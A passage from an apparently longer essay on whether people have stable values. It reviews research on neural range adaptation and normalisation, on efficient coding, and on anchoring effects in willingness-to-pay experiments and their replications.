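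Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, report that cells adapt partly from one trial to the next but seem to need at least 10 to 20 trials to adapt fully. This delay could explain why the gap between bids in the pain auction kept growing during a block. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, found that cells adjusted only partly to both the highest and the lowest value on offer, so their firing still carried some information about absolute value.

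In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* (2014), Cox and Kable found signs of range adaptation in people. Participants chose between a fixed payment now and a later payment that varied. The later payments covered a narrow range of values in one condition and a wide range in the other, and activity in several brain regions seemed to rescale to match.

### Dividing by recent values

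Neuroscientists often describe this kind of rescaling with a formula called divisive normalisation, which they first used for cells in the visual cortex. For values that arrive one after another, a simple version is

signal = value / (constant + average of recent values).

To apply it to the pain auction, we can treat each shock's pain rating (4, 6 or 8) as the value of avoiding that shock and set the constant to 2.

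| Shock | Average pain in the block | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Low, in a block with medium | 5 | 0.57 |
| Medium, in a block with low | 5 | 0.86 |
| Medium, in a block with high | 7 | 0.67 |
| High, in a block with medium | 7 | 0.89 |

The medium shock produces a stronger signal among low shocks than among high ones, and the volunteers' bids moved in the same direction. The high shock produces a slightly stronger signal than the medium shock does in either block. Rank-based judgement gives that second result only if people remember shocks from earlier blocks.

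But the result depends on the constant. With any constant below 1, a medium shock among low ones would produce a stronger signal than a high shock among medium ones. With a constant of 50, the two signals for the medium shock would differ by less than 4 per cent. As with the habit model, a researcher has to use the bids to estimate the size of the change.

*Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* (Louie, Khaw and Glimcher, 2013) also applies the formula to options that people see side by side. If a third option adds to the bottom of the fraction, it weakens the signals for the other two and brings them closer together, so people should confuse those two options more often. Louie and colleagues reported this effect, but Sebastian Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce it in 2020. The evidence for normalisation over time comes from different experiments.

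### Bidding for snacks

Khaw, Glimcher and Louie (2017), in *Normalized value coding explains dynamic adaptation in the human valuation process*, tested whether recent values change what people will pay. They had 43 adults bid up to $6 for each of 30 snacks in a random-price auction. The experiment ran like this:

1. Participants bid three times for each snack, and the researchers picked out each person's ten highest-valued and ten lowest-valued snacks.
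2. Participants rated the pleasantness of one of these sets of ten, seeing each snack about 30 times.
3. They bid on all 30 snacks again.
4. They rated the other set of ten in the same way.
5. They bid on all 30 snacks one last time.

The researchers randomly chose who rated the high-valued snacks first. People bid an average of 5 cents more for the same snack after rating low-valued snacks than after rating high-valued ones. Average bids were between $1.50 and $1.80, so the difference was about 3 per cent. One participant's bids differed by 30 cents.

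Boredom with the snacks people had just rated doesn't explain the shift, which also appeared for the ten middling snacks that nobody had to rate. Khaw and colleagues also say that low-valued snacks raise bids, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that high-valued snacks lower them. Compared with the first round, bids fell clearly after high-valued snacks but did not rise reliably after low-valued ones. The rise appeared only when the researchers compared each bid with the bids for the same snack in the previous round, which they did because bids drifted over the session.

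The shift was largest at the start of each round of bidding and faded as people bid on the full mix of snacks. Khaw and colleagues estimated the rate of fading from averages over 15 bids at a time. If their fitted rates apply to each group of 15, half of the shift disappeared in about 20 bids after low-valued snacks, but would have taken about 100 bids to disappear after high-valued ones, more than the 90 in a round.

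People's bids were otherwise very consistent. The correlation between their first and third bids for a snack was 0.89. Khaw and colleagues then gave each snack a single fixed value, its average bid across the whole session, and divided it by a term that grew with the values from the previous 60 trials. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual bids. This was a fairly easy test, because the fixed values already reflected how much each person liked each snack. Predicting changes in bids was harder, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72.

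This is probably the best direct evidence that a value can stay steady while the brain signal carrying it adapts, and it suggests that adaptation barely matters for familiar snacks. But consistent bids can't show that people held these fixed values before they were asked to bid.

### Rescaling that doesn't change choices

Range adaptation could distort choices far more seriously than by moving a bid 5 cents. Suppose one group of cells represents juice A, another represents juice B, and a monkey picks whichever juice produces more firing. The experimenter offers up to 2 drops of A and up to 5 drops of B, and each group fires at its maximum for the largest amount offered. One drop of A and 2.5 drops of B then each produce half the maximum firing, so the monkey is indifferent between them. If the experimenter starts offering up to 10 drops of B, the cells for B adapt, and it takes 5 drops to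 produce half their maximum firing. One drop of A is now worth 5 drops of B to the monkey, although its taste for juice hasn't changed.

Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, tested this by doubling or halving the range of one juice partway through each of 220 sessions with two monkeys. If the monkeys had compared the cells' firing directly, the exchange rate between the juices would have changed by a factor of two. It hardly changed, with the ratio of the rates in the two parts of a session averaging 1.006.

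The monkeys' brains must have corrected for the rescaling somewhere between these cells and the final choice. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that connections to the next group of cells grow stronger or weaker as the range changes. Rescaling still helps after this correction, because random variation in firing obscures less value when each pound adds more spikes. Suppose a cell's firing varies randomly by 5 spikes per second. If each pound adds 10 spikes, that variation is worth 50 pence, but if each pound adds only 1 spike, it is worth £5. Rustichini and colleagues prove that, for cells whose firing changes linearly with value, range adaptation gives the animal the highest average payoff even after the correction.

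If the correction is complete, a narrower range of rewards should make choices more precise without changing which option the animal prefers. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie, 2018) found that monkeys' choices were indeed more sensitive to differences in value when recent rewards had varied less.

The pain auction looks more like the uncorrected case. When Vlaev and colleagues doubled the range of money, the price of relief roughly doubled too. This would happen if the volunteers' signal for money rescaled, their signal for pain didn't, and nothing corrected the mismatch. This explanation is only a conjecture, since the bidding scale could have produced the same result. But laboratory monkeys usually train for a long time before anyone records from their cells, and the volunteers had much less practice, so their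 brains may not have learned the correction.

Even trained monkeys don't always correct completely for adaptation. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* (2021) reports an experiment in which monkeys' utility curves, inferred from their choices, partly adapted to the rewards on offer. This may be compatible with Rustichini and colleagues' result, because the curve for each juice could change shape while the exchange rate between two juices stayed much the same.

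### Noise and expectations

A brain with noisy signals could also improve its guesses by taking into account what is usual. If you glimpse a price tag and think it says £80 in a shop where most things cost £20, you may do well to suspect that you misread it. Statisticians call this Bayesian inference. In the simplest case,

estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × usual value,

where w = spread² / (spread² + noise²). The spread is how much values vary in that setting, and the noise is how much readings of the same value vary.

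If noise and spread are equal, w is 0.5. A reading of 20 then becomes 16 where the usual value is 12, and 24 where the usual value is 28. If the noise is only half the spread, w is 0.8 and the estimates are 18.4 and 21.6. Psychologists call this movement towards the usual value assimilation. Anchoring, in which a price moves towards a number someone has just seen, goes in the same direction.

Under this simple Bayesian account, if noise and spread are equal, a medium shock rated 6 would seem like 5.5 in a block with an average of 5, and like 6.5 in a block with an average of 7. Volunteers should then have paid less for relief when the other shocks were low. They paid more, so the account can't explain the pain auction by itself.

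A more elaborate version can predict contrast. Polanía, Woodford and Ruff (2019), in *Efficient coding of subjective value*, propose that the brain makes a Bayesian guess about value from an efficient code, one that carries as much information as the brain's limited resources allow. This code represents common values finely and rare ones coarsely. Polanía and colleagues use the model to explain why people's choices vary so much even when they are choosing as well as they can.

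An invented example shows where the contrast comes from. Suppose the brain records a value as a percentile of the values in its surroundings, and the 50th, 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles are 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40. Noise is equally likely to leave the percentile unchanged, raise it by 10 points or lower it by 10 points. An item worth 25 is at the 70th percentile. If the reading is 70, the item is equally likely to be at 60, 70 or 80, so the best guess is the average of 22, 25 and 30, which is 25.7. By the same method, a reading of 60 gives 22.3 and a reading of 80 gives 31.7. The average guess is 26.6, which is further from the median of 20 than the true value of 25 is. This happens because the gaps between percentiles widen as values become rarer, so upward errors change the guess more than downward errors do.

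Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker worked out the theory for vision in 2015 and showed that the direction of the error depends on the source of the noise. Noise inside the code pushes estimates away from common stimuli, as in the example, while noise in the stimulus itself, such as blur in a picture, pulls estimates towards them. Michael Hahn and Wei extended the theory in 2024. They separated the total error into a pull towards common values, a push away from the values the code represents most precisely, and an effect of the ends of the scale, and found that either the pull or the push can be larger.

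The next table applies these ideas to the pain auction. Its right-hand column compares the price of relief from a medium shock in the two kinds of block.

| Assumption about the brain | Price among low shocks, compared with high |
|---|---|
| The signal rescales and nothing corrects it | Higher |
| The signal rescales and a later stage corrects it fully | The same |
| The signal has a fixed scale, and the brain allows for what is usual | Lower |
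| The code is efficient, and most of the noise is inside it | Higher |
| The code is efficient, and most of the noise is in the shock | Lower |

An experimenter would have to change the noise deliberately to test the theory of efficient coding. For example, the sample shock could stay the same strength for some volunteers and vary unpredictably around that strength for others. If efficient coding causes the contrast between blocks, the added variation should shrink or even reverse it.

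Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin tested a different prediction of efficient coding in experiments with money, published in 2022. They changed which payoffs people saw most often when choosing between a gamble and a sure sum. Choices responded more strongly to differences between payoffs in the range people saw most often. This supports the idea that people represent common sums more precisely, but it doesn't show that their estimates shift away from the usual sum.

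### Learning rescaled values

When people learn what something is worth by trying it, the rescaling may happen before they store the value. In 2015, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn about two pairs of options. In one pair, both options sometimes gave a reward, one more often than the other. In the other pair, both sometimes gave a punishment, one less often than the other. People later had to choose between the worse option from the reward pair and the better option from the punishment pair, and they tended to choose the one that had punished them.

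Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Palminteri found a similar mistake in 2021 using only gains. A win was worth 10 points in one pair of options and 1 point in the other. In each pair, the better option won 75% of the time and the worse option 25%.

| Option | Average points | Rescaled within its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Better, 10-point pair | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Worse, 10-point pair | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Better, 1-point pair | 0.75 | 0.75 |
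| Worse, 1-point pair | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who stored the rescaled values would do well as long as the pairs stayed the same. But if she had to choose between the worse 10-point option and the better 1-point option, she would take the second and earn less than a third as much. Many participants made this kind of mistake. The researchers also found that people rescaled more, and made more of these mistakes, when the original task was easier to learn.

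This is harder to undo than the rescaling in Rustichini's monkeys, which a later stage could reverse because the brain still had information about the range. A learner who remembers that an option was worth 0.25 can't recover its value in points unless she also remembers which pair it came from.

Bavard and Palminteri then asked which formula describes the rescaling. Suppose two options are worth 20 and 80, and the experimenter adds one worth 50. The range still runs from 20 to 80, so range adaptation leaves the best option with a value of 1. Divisive normalisation, which divides by the total, would reduce its value from 0.8 (80/100) to 0.53 (80/150). In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023), they conclude that divisive normalisation does not describe people's learning well, and that there is little evidence for it in the brain's main valuation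 areas. However, *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports such evidence from monkeys. The fit to the snack bids can't distinguish the two formulas, because range adaptation would also lower bids after a run of high-valued snacks.

Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins doubt that people rescale values at all in these tasks. In 2023 they suggested that people give themselves an extra reward for reaching a goal, such as getting the best outcome available. A simple form of their model is

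felt reward = w × points + (1 − w) × goal,

where goal is 1 if the person got the best outcome available and 0 otherwise. Winning 1 point then feels good if the only alternative was nothing, but disappointing if the alternative was 10. Across seven studies, the model explained people's choices as well as range adaptation did, or better.

The two accounts differ most over middling outcomes. If 20, 50 and 80 points are possible, range adaptation gives 50 points half the value of the best outcome, whereas in Molinaro and Collins's model 50 points brings no reward for meeting the goal. The accounts also differ over what remains stable. In the goal account, a person may know exactly what 10 points are worth but still choose badly later because she learned which options had met her goal.

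Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, make goals even more central. They suggest that a person has desired levels of things such as food, water, money and status, and that something is rewarding if it brings her closer to those levels. Suppose her desired levels of water and food are both 10, and she is at 4 for water and 8 for food. Measured in a straight line, she is 6.3 units from her goal. One unit of water would reduce that distance by 0.94 and one unit of food by only 0.24, so she would prefer the water. After a long drink, she would prefer the food. Her choices would change even though her desired levels stayed the same and no signal had to rescale.

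### Does the brain represent value at all?

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), question whether the brain usually assigns each option a value and then compares the values, as most of this work assumes. They use "value" to mean a number on a single scale that covers apples, money, rest and everything else. They accept that the brain can work out such a number when it has to, but doubt that it usually does.

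Part of their argument is that many other things vary with value. A better juice attracts more attention and a more vigorous response, so cells that track either will seem to track value. Cells that only represent which juice is on offer can also seem to track value, because with three juices, some of those cells will happen to fire most for the best juice and least for the worst.

Hayden and Niv also point to 1999 recordings from monkeys by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz. Cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute this to range adaptation. Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the cells represent which option the monkey prefers. In that case, the comparison has already happened by the time the cells fire, and researchers would have to look elsewhere for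 any values that went into it.

They suggest instead that people and animals often learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal could strengthen its tendency to press a lever whenever the result was better than expected, and weaken it whenever the result was worse. Its tendencies might end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal would get as much juice as possible, but nobody could tell from those numbers that the fourth lever was as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first. This would also explain why Palminteri's participants chose the option that punished them, since they had learned to pick it.

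Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had already set out much of the opposing evidence. A cell that represented the value of apple juice fired in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water, which is hard to explain if it represented only a preference between the two drinks on offer. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex also contradicted themselves more often when choosing between foods, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory has since changed monkeys' choices by electrically stimulating this region. This shows that the cells influence choices, but they would do so whether they represented values or preferences.

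The idea that the cells represent only features of the juice has also lost some support. In *Correction*, McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) amended a paper in which they had suggested that such features might explain apparent value signals in several studies. They acknowledged that Padoa-Schioppa and a colleague had argued strongly against this in 2006. The steepness of the cells' responses to the two juices in a session had varied with how much the monkey valued one relative to the other. A code for taste or amount alone would not easily produce that pattern.

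Hayden and Niv's case is therefore weaker for trained monkeys choosing between juices than for people learning which button to press. They propose a stricter test, which to their knowledge nobody had carried out. If cells represent value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice should together produce the same activity as one offer of 0.1 millilitres, even when the monkey has never seen that combination before. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* (2023) comes close to this test. It describes cells in monkeys whose responses depended on how much the animal liked a bundle of two rewards, and changed as the animal had its fill of one of them. But cells can respond equally to equally attractive bundles without adding up the values of the parts, so this evidence doesn't replace the proposed test.

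## Whether arbitrary numbers change what people will pay

Unlike the shocks a volunteer has just felt, the last digits of her US social security number give her no reason to pay more or less to avoid the next shock. If people with high digits bid more, their circumstances can't explain it, so the digits are a severe test of the idea that each person has her own value for a thing. Such a shift would be called anchoring, with the digits as the anchor.

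### Wine, keyboards and social security numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 34 became $34, and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. Each student then stated the most they would pay for each product. Either answer could be binding, the second through a random-price auction.

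The table compares the average bids of the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 people, so the exact ratios mean little. But the correlation between digits and bids was between 0.32 and 0.52 for every product.

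The students still ranked similar products sensibly. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the ordinary one. On average, the group with the lowest digits bid 1.36 times as much for the rare wine as for the ordinary one, and the group with the highest digits bid 1.35 times as much. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. A person's starting valuation is arbitrary, but her later valuations are ordered sensibly around it.

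They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices and no exact figure within it. A student may be sure that a bottle of ordinary wine is worth between $5 and $30 to her. She would easily refuse to pay $40, but at $25 she has to decide somehow, and her answer becomes a precedent. After agreeing to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she can hardly offer $20 for a better one. This is close to Chater's idea that people reuse their past improvisations.

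If Ariely and colleagues are right, orderly demand is poor evidence of underlying preferences. They credit this point to Gary Becker, who made it in 1962, before he and Stigler argued for fixed tastes. Suppose a shopper has £10 for apples and pears and splits it between them at random. On average she spends £5 on apples, which buys ten apples at 50 pence each but five at £1. Her demand for apples is orderly, falling as the price rises, even though she has no preference between the two fruits.

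### Putting a price on noise

A student who isn't sure what a keyboard is worth might treat any price she sees as a clue. Ariely and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an unpleasant, high-pitched noise. Like the shocks in the pain auction, the noise has no market price.

In the first of these experiments, 132 people, most of them students, heard the noise for 30 seconds. One group then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another said whether they would for 50 cents, and a third got no such question. Everyone then stated the least they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, three times for each length. The average asking price was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 44 cents in the group with no anchor and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. The 50-cent group earned an average of $1.53, against $2.16 in the 10-cent group, because their higher asking prices meant they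 got fewer paid trials.

Prices fell somewhat in all the groups after the first round, but the gap between the groups showed no sign of narrowing over nine trials. People did ask for more money when the noise was longer, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds.

The next experiment, with 90 students, used social security digits again and noises ten times as long. Students with digits below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and the others asked for $5.76. The order of the noises also affected how much students asked for.

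| Length of noise | Price when the shortest came first | Price when the longest came first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Within each column, people appear to know what they want, but prices in the left column are nearly $2 higher throughout. People seem to have picked a first price without much regard for the length of the noise, then adjusted up or down from it.

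Ariely and colleagues then tested the effect in a market, with 53 students in groups of six to eight. They first asked each group about a payment of either 10 cents or $1. In every round, the three lowest bidders heard the noise and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Average bids for the 60-second noise were 67 cents after the low anchor and $2.11 after the high one. Bids converged over time within most groups, but the gap between low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not narrow. We would expect this if market prices shape people's valuations, since everyone in a group had started from the same number.

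In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises, each after seeing a different anchor. Half saw the anchors in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the rest saw them in the opposite order. For the last noise, the students who had started with the 10-cent anchor asked for 45 cents, and those who had started with the 90-cent anchor asked for 63. The first anchor still mattered more than the latest one, even though the first had come with a different noise.

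Students with high digits still ranked the noise no worse than other students did on a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. As with the two equally painful shocks in *Prices Need No Preferences*, the price changed without a change in the ranking.

How much of one discomfort people will accept to avoid another can also be arbitrary. In the paper's last experiment, 59 participants chose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. Because the choice didn't involve money, this result makes it harder to believe that people know how bad things are but not how to convert this into money.

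### Paying to hear a poem

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence and pretends it is a privilege, until his friends pay him to let them do it. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked whether people can be unsure if an experience is even good or bad.

In one experiment, 146 students heard that their professor would be reading poetry by Walt Whitman. Half had to say whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. In the first group, 3 per cent would pay, and in the second, 59 per cent would attend for the money. The students then learned that the reading was free. In the first group, 35 per cent wanted to know the time and place, compared with 8 per cent in the second.

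Students might reasonably guess that an event is worth attending if it charges for tickets and not if it pays its audience. In a later version, the professor therefore read aloud for a minute first, and the last digit of each student's social security number decided which question that student answered. Both questions were on the same sheet, so everyone could see that the choice was arbitrary. The gap remained, with 49 per cent willing to attend for free after the question about paying and 9 per cent after the question about being paid.

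The effect is large, but the experiment used an experience that was likely to produce it. Ariely and colleagues say they deliberately chose something ambiguous, and a professor reading Whitman is amusing, embarrassing and dull in uncertain proportions. An electric shock is not ambiguous in this way. In the later version, the wording of the question changed many students' answers, but the average student wanted compensation after either question, $1.13 in one case and $4.46 in the other. The students had used their digit as the dollar amount in the question, and its size made no difference to their valuations.

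### Attempts to repeat the results

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis published the first serious challenge in 2012. Collins notes in *Replicating anchoring effects* that they found only very weak effects. They asked 78 people to bid on six products much like those in the original study, but used random numbers from a computer. The numbers had no significant effect on bids for any of the six, and people with the highest numbers bid a little less than those with the lowest. They also found no effect when people sold goods or priced lotteries.

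Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. People asked for an average of 19.6 cents after the 10-cent anchor and 25.2 cents after the 50-cent one. This 29 per cent rise was not statistically significant, and the rise in the original was 50 per cent. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71. Maniadis and colleagues estimated an effect of about 0.94 for the original from its published statistics, but could not check this because the original data are lost.

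Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the new result was entirely consistent with the old one. The confidence interval included zero, but it also included effects that most psychologists would call sizeable. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could not lower them much. If an anchor doubled someone's price from 3 cents to 6, she might round both to 5 and show no effect. They also argued that the original paper's five significant results were too strong to have come from selective reporting.

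The reply is right that the Bologna experiment can't show that anchoring is absent, and Maniadis and colleagues themselves say that it is not conclusive. But an experiment that is compatible with almost any answer doesn't support the original either. Their broader argument is about how much to believe a surprising result in the first place. By Bayes' rule,

chance that a significant result is true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior)),

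where the prior is how likely the effect seemed beforehand, power is the chance of detecting a real effect, and 0.05 is the usual rate of false alarms. If the prior is 10 per cent and the power is 80 per cent, a significant result has a 64 per cent chance of being true. If the power is only 30 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent. When another team with 80 per cent power then gets the same result, that 40 per cent rises to 91.

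Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the attempts disagreed. In their first experiment, 116 students bid on six products after taking a number from their social security number or from a shuffled deck of cards. Some took part in class and others in a laboratory. Each extra dollar in the number raised the average bid by 19 cents, and neither the source of the number nor the setting made a detectable difference. A second experiment, with 82 students, found an effect whether the instructor described the task as a class exercise or as research. In a third, 216 students drew a new number for each product, and the effect persisted even when they first recalled what they had paid for similar things, as about half did.

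When Yoon and colleagues combined their results with three earlier studies, the average correlation between anchor and bid was 0.27. Only the 2012 study found no effect. Part of the explanation, they found, is that an anchor works better when it falls among the prices people might plausibly pay. For chocolates, $25 was already above 91 per cent of bids in their first experiment, so $25 and $75 were both implausibly high. For the keyboard, $25 was above only 24 per cent of bids and $75 above 91 per cent. The correlation was 0.12 for chocolates and 0.26 for the keyboard. The 2012 study had used anchors that spread less widely across the plausible prices, but not by enough to explain the whole difference.

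### When people roll the dice themselves

In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) made it as obvious as possible that the number was arbitrary. Each of 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice, with an experimenter watching, to set a price. A six and a four, for example, gave €6.40. They then said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and stated the lowest price they would accept.

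People with numbers above the median asked for €6.07 on average and the others for €5.79. Each extra euro in the number raised the price by about 2 cents, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. The upper end is below the 19 cents that Yoon and colleagues found for each dollar. The numbers ranged from zero to €9.90, which covered the plausible prices well, so an implausible range can't explain the weak effect.

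Afterwards the participants traded the wine in markets of two or eight people, where they could see one another's offers. Those who had valued it below the middle of their group raised their price by an average of €0.62, and those who had valued it higher lowered theirs by €1.23. To check that extreme answers weren't just drifting back towards the average by chance, the researchers measured how far each person's price was from the group's original average. The distance fell from €2.06 to €1.64. In the larger markets, people gave less weight to their own earlier price. They may have been copying each other, or reasonably using the offers to guess the bottle's shop price.

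Ioannidis and colleagues then compared earlier experiments with real payments. They found no effect of anchors on prices where people could see that the number was uninformative. The effect was clear where the number was informative or people could have taken it to be, and it was larger for unfamiliar goods such as noises than for familiar ones such as wine. They conclude that people are too ready to believe a number is relevant, and that a number they know to be meaningless doesn't stay in their minds. Social security numbers may not seem meaningless to everyone, since in two earlier experiments by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, 34 and 15 per cent of participants said they had thought theirs was informative.

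This attractive explanation depends on a debatable classification. Ioannidis and colleagues classed the card-deck experiments as questionable because the instructions didn't rule out a link between the card and the true price, but it is hard to see what link a student would imagine after drawing a card from a shuffled deck. The group of clearly uninformative anchors contains only their own experiment and those of the 2012 study. Yoon and colleagues did compare cards with social security numbers, but their groups of 68 and 48 people were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

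### How large the effect is

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of anchors and prices from 24 articles. The average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.34. Earlier studies tended to find larger effects than later ones. The next table divides the results by the kind of number used as an anchor, though the category in its last row overlaps with the others.

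| Kind of number | Studies | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently relevant, such as what someone else paid | 10 | 0.42 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| A fixed figure with no explanation | 20 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.43 |
| Explicitly random | 23 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| On a different scale from the price, such as a percentage | 6 | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.29 |

The average correlation was 0.31 without real payments and 0.16 when every participant had at least one decision carried out for real money. But this difference was no longer reliable once Li, Maniadis and Sedikides controlled for other features of the studies, so it is weak evidence that real payments make people more careful.

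*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review, seems to find a larger effect. It covers judgements of all kinds, including factual questions such as the length of a river. In 1,280 comparisons between high and low anchors, the average effect was 0.83 standard deviations, and it remained large after corrections for publication bias. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to roughly 0.55 standard deviations. Many people have no idea how long a river is, so a number can change their estimates a lot. The review also reports weaker effects, or none, when the numbers were random or people had an incentive to answer well. Numbers that people merely happen to see, such as the one on a player's shirt, seem to have the least effect, which the blog Replication Index puts at very small or zero.

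These averages may still be too high, because small studies that find significant effects tend to overestimate them. If a study has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the true effect (its power), its estimate must be at least 1.36 times the true size to be statistically significant. If journals publish mainly significant results, they will then publish mainly overestimates. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, estimate that anchoring experiments, including replications, routinely have no more power than this. They repeated an experiment in which an anchor had apparently raised bids by 31 per cent, with enough participants to increase its power from 46 to 96 per cent, and were able to reject an effect of that size.

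Field evidence also suggests smaller effects. In pay-what-you-want experiments with more than 19,000 participants in all, Minah Jung and colleagues found that higher suggested amounts raised payments by about 13 per cent on average. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides left this work out because such payments aren't quite a measure of willingness to pay.

A correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between a price people have to consider and the price they name just afterward seems credible, and perhaps 0.4 if the first price looks relevant. If they know the number is random, the correlation is probably 0.2 at most, and it may be close to zero if they generated the number themselves and understand that it means nothing. The threefold differences reported in 2003 are not a good guide to the usual effect.

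A modest correlation can still mean a large difference in money. With a correlation of 0.27, the anchor accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in bids, mainly because people differ in what they like. Yet in the first experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the fitted average bid was about $21 for people who drew the number 10 and $36 for people who drew 90.

### How long an anchor lasts, and why noise matters

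In the noise experiments, the effect of the first number lasted the whole session, but sessions took only about 25 minutes. Yoon and Fong looked at longer-lasting effects in another paper from 2019 and concluded that uninformative anchors persistently affect people's valuations. According to Ioannidis and colleagues, people with high numbers in those experiments bid about a third more than people with low ones.

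If an anchor's effect lasts, someone who bids $36 because of a card she drew will bid about the same next month and seem to have a settled preference. But if anchors account for 7 per cent of the variation in bids, even a permanent effect could add only about 0.07 to the correlation between two sets of bids. That effect alone could not produce the correlation of 0.89 that Khaw and colleagues found for snacks, although many arbitrary influences of this size might together do so.

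Anchors should matter most to people who are least sure. Lee and Morewedge (2021), in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, separate the bias that pulls a judgement towards a number from the random variation, or noise, in the judgement. People's estimates of a quantity vary more as the quantity gets larger. Suppose someone looking at 20 sweets in a jar would accept any figure from 16 to 24, and with 200 sweets any figure from 160 to 240. If a high anchor moves her halfway from the middle of the range to the top, the same bias adds 2 to her first estimate and 20 to her second, because the second range is wider. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring effects grew as the stimuli got larger.

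This would help explain why Ioannidis and colleagues found stronger effects for unfamiliar goods. It also means that researchers can use anchoring effects to measure uncertainty. If a number moves someone's price for a new gadget by $15 and their price for bread by 5 cents, their range of acceptable prices is probably much narrower for bread.

### What a small effect means for the three views

A small anchoring effect is less of a problem than it first appears for the view that we value things only by comparison. In decision by sampling, an anchor is one more remembered price to compare against. Suppose a shopper remembers ten prices, five below £20 and five above it. After she considers £90, £20 exceeds 5 of the 11 prices, or 45 per cent. After she considers £3, it exceeds 6 of the 11, or 55 per cent. A price of £20 therefore feels slightly cheaper after the high number, and she will pay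 slightly more. The theory gets the direction and modest size of the effect right, even though the same kind of comparison pushes the price of a medium shock away from the shocks around it. The theory has more trouble with the die, because a number that someone has just rolled should also be in memory. She would have to exclude it as irrelevant, and the theory doesn't explain how she does that.

Defenders of stable preferences can point to the die result and to the fact that relevant-looking numbers have the largest effects, since it is sensible for a buyer to treat a price as information about quality or resale value. They can also point out that an average can hide differences between people. If one person in five moved her bid by a full dollar for every dollar in the anchor, and the other four ignored it, the average effect would be 20 cents per dollar, very close to what Yoon and colleagues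 found. Most people would then have firm prices. Researchers could check whether the effect comes from a minority whose bids stay close to their anchors or from small shifts in everyone's bids.

The order of the noises is a bigger problem for this view. In Bologna, as in the original experiments, people who started with the shortest noise asked for more overall than those who started with the longest, by roughly 30 per cent. This difference is about as large as the anchor's effect in the same experiment, though it could partly be chance, since there were fewer than 60 people in each order. But these people had sampled the noise and knew how long each one would last, so it is hard to say what relevant information the order could have given them.

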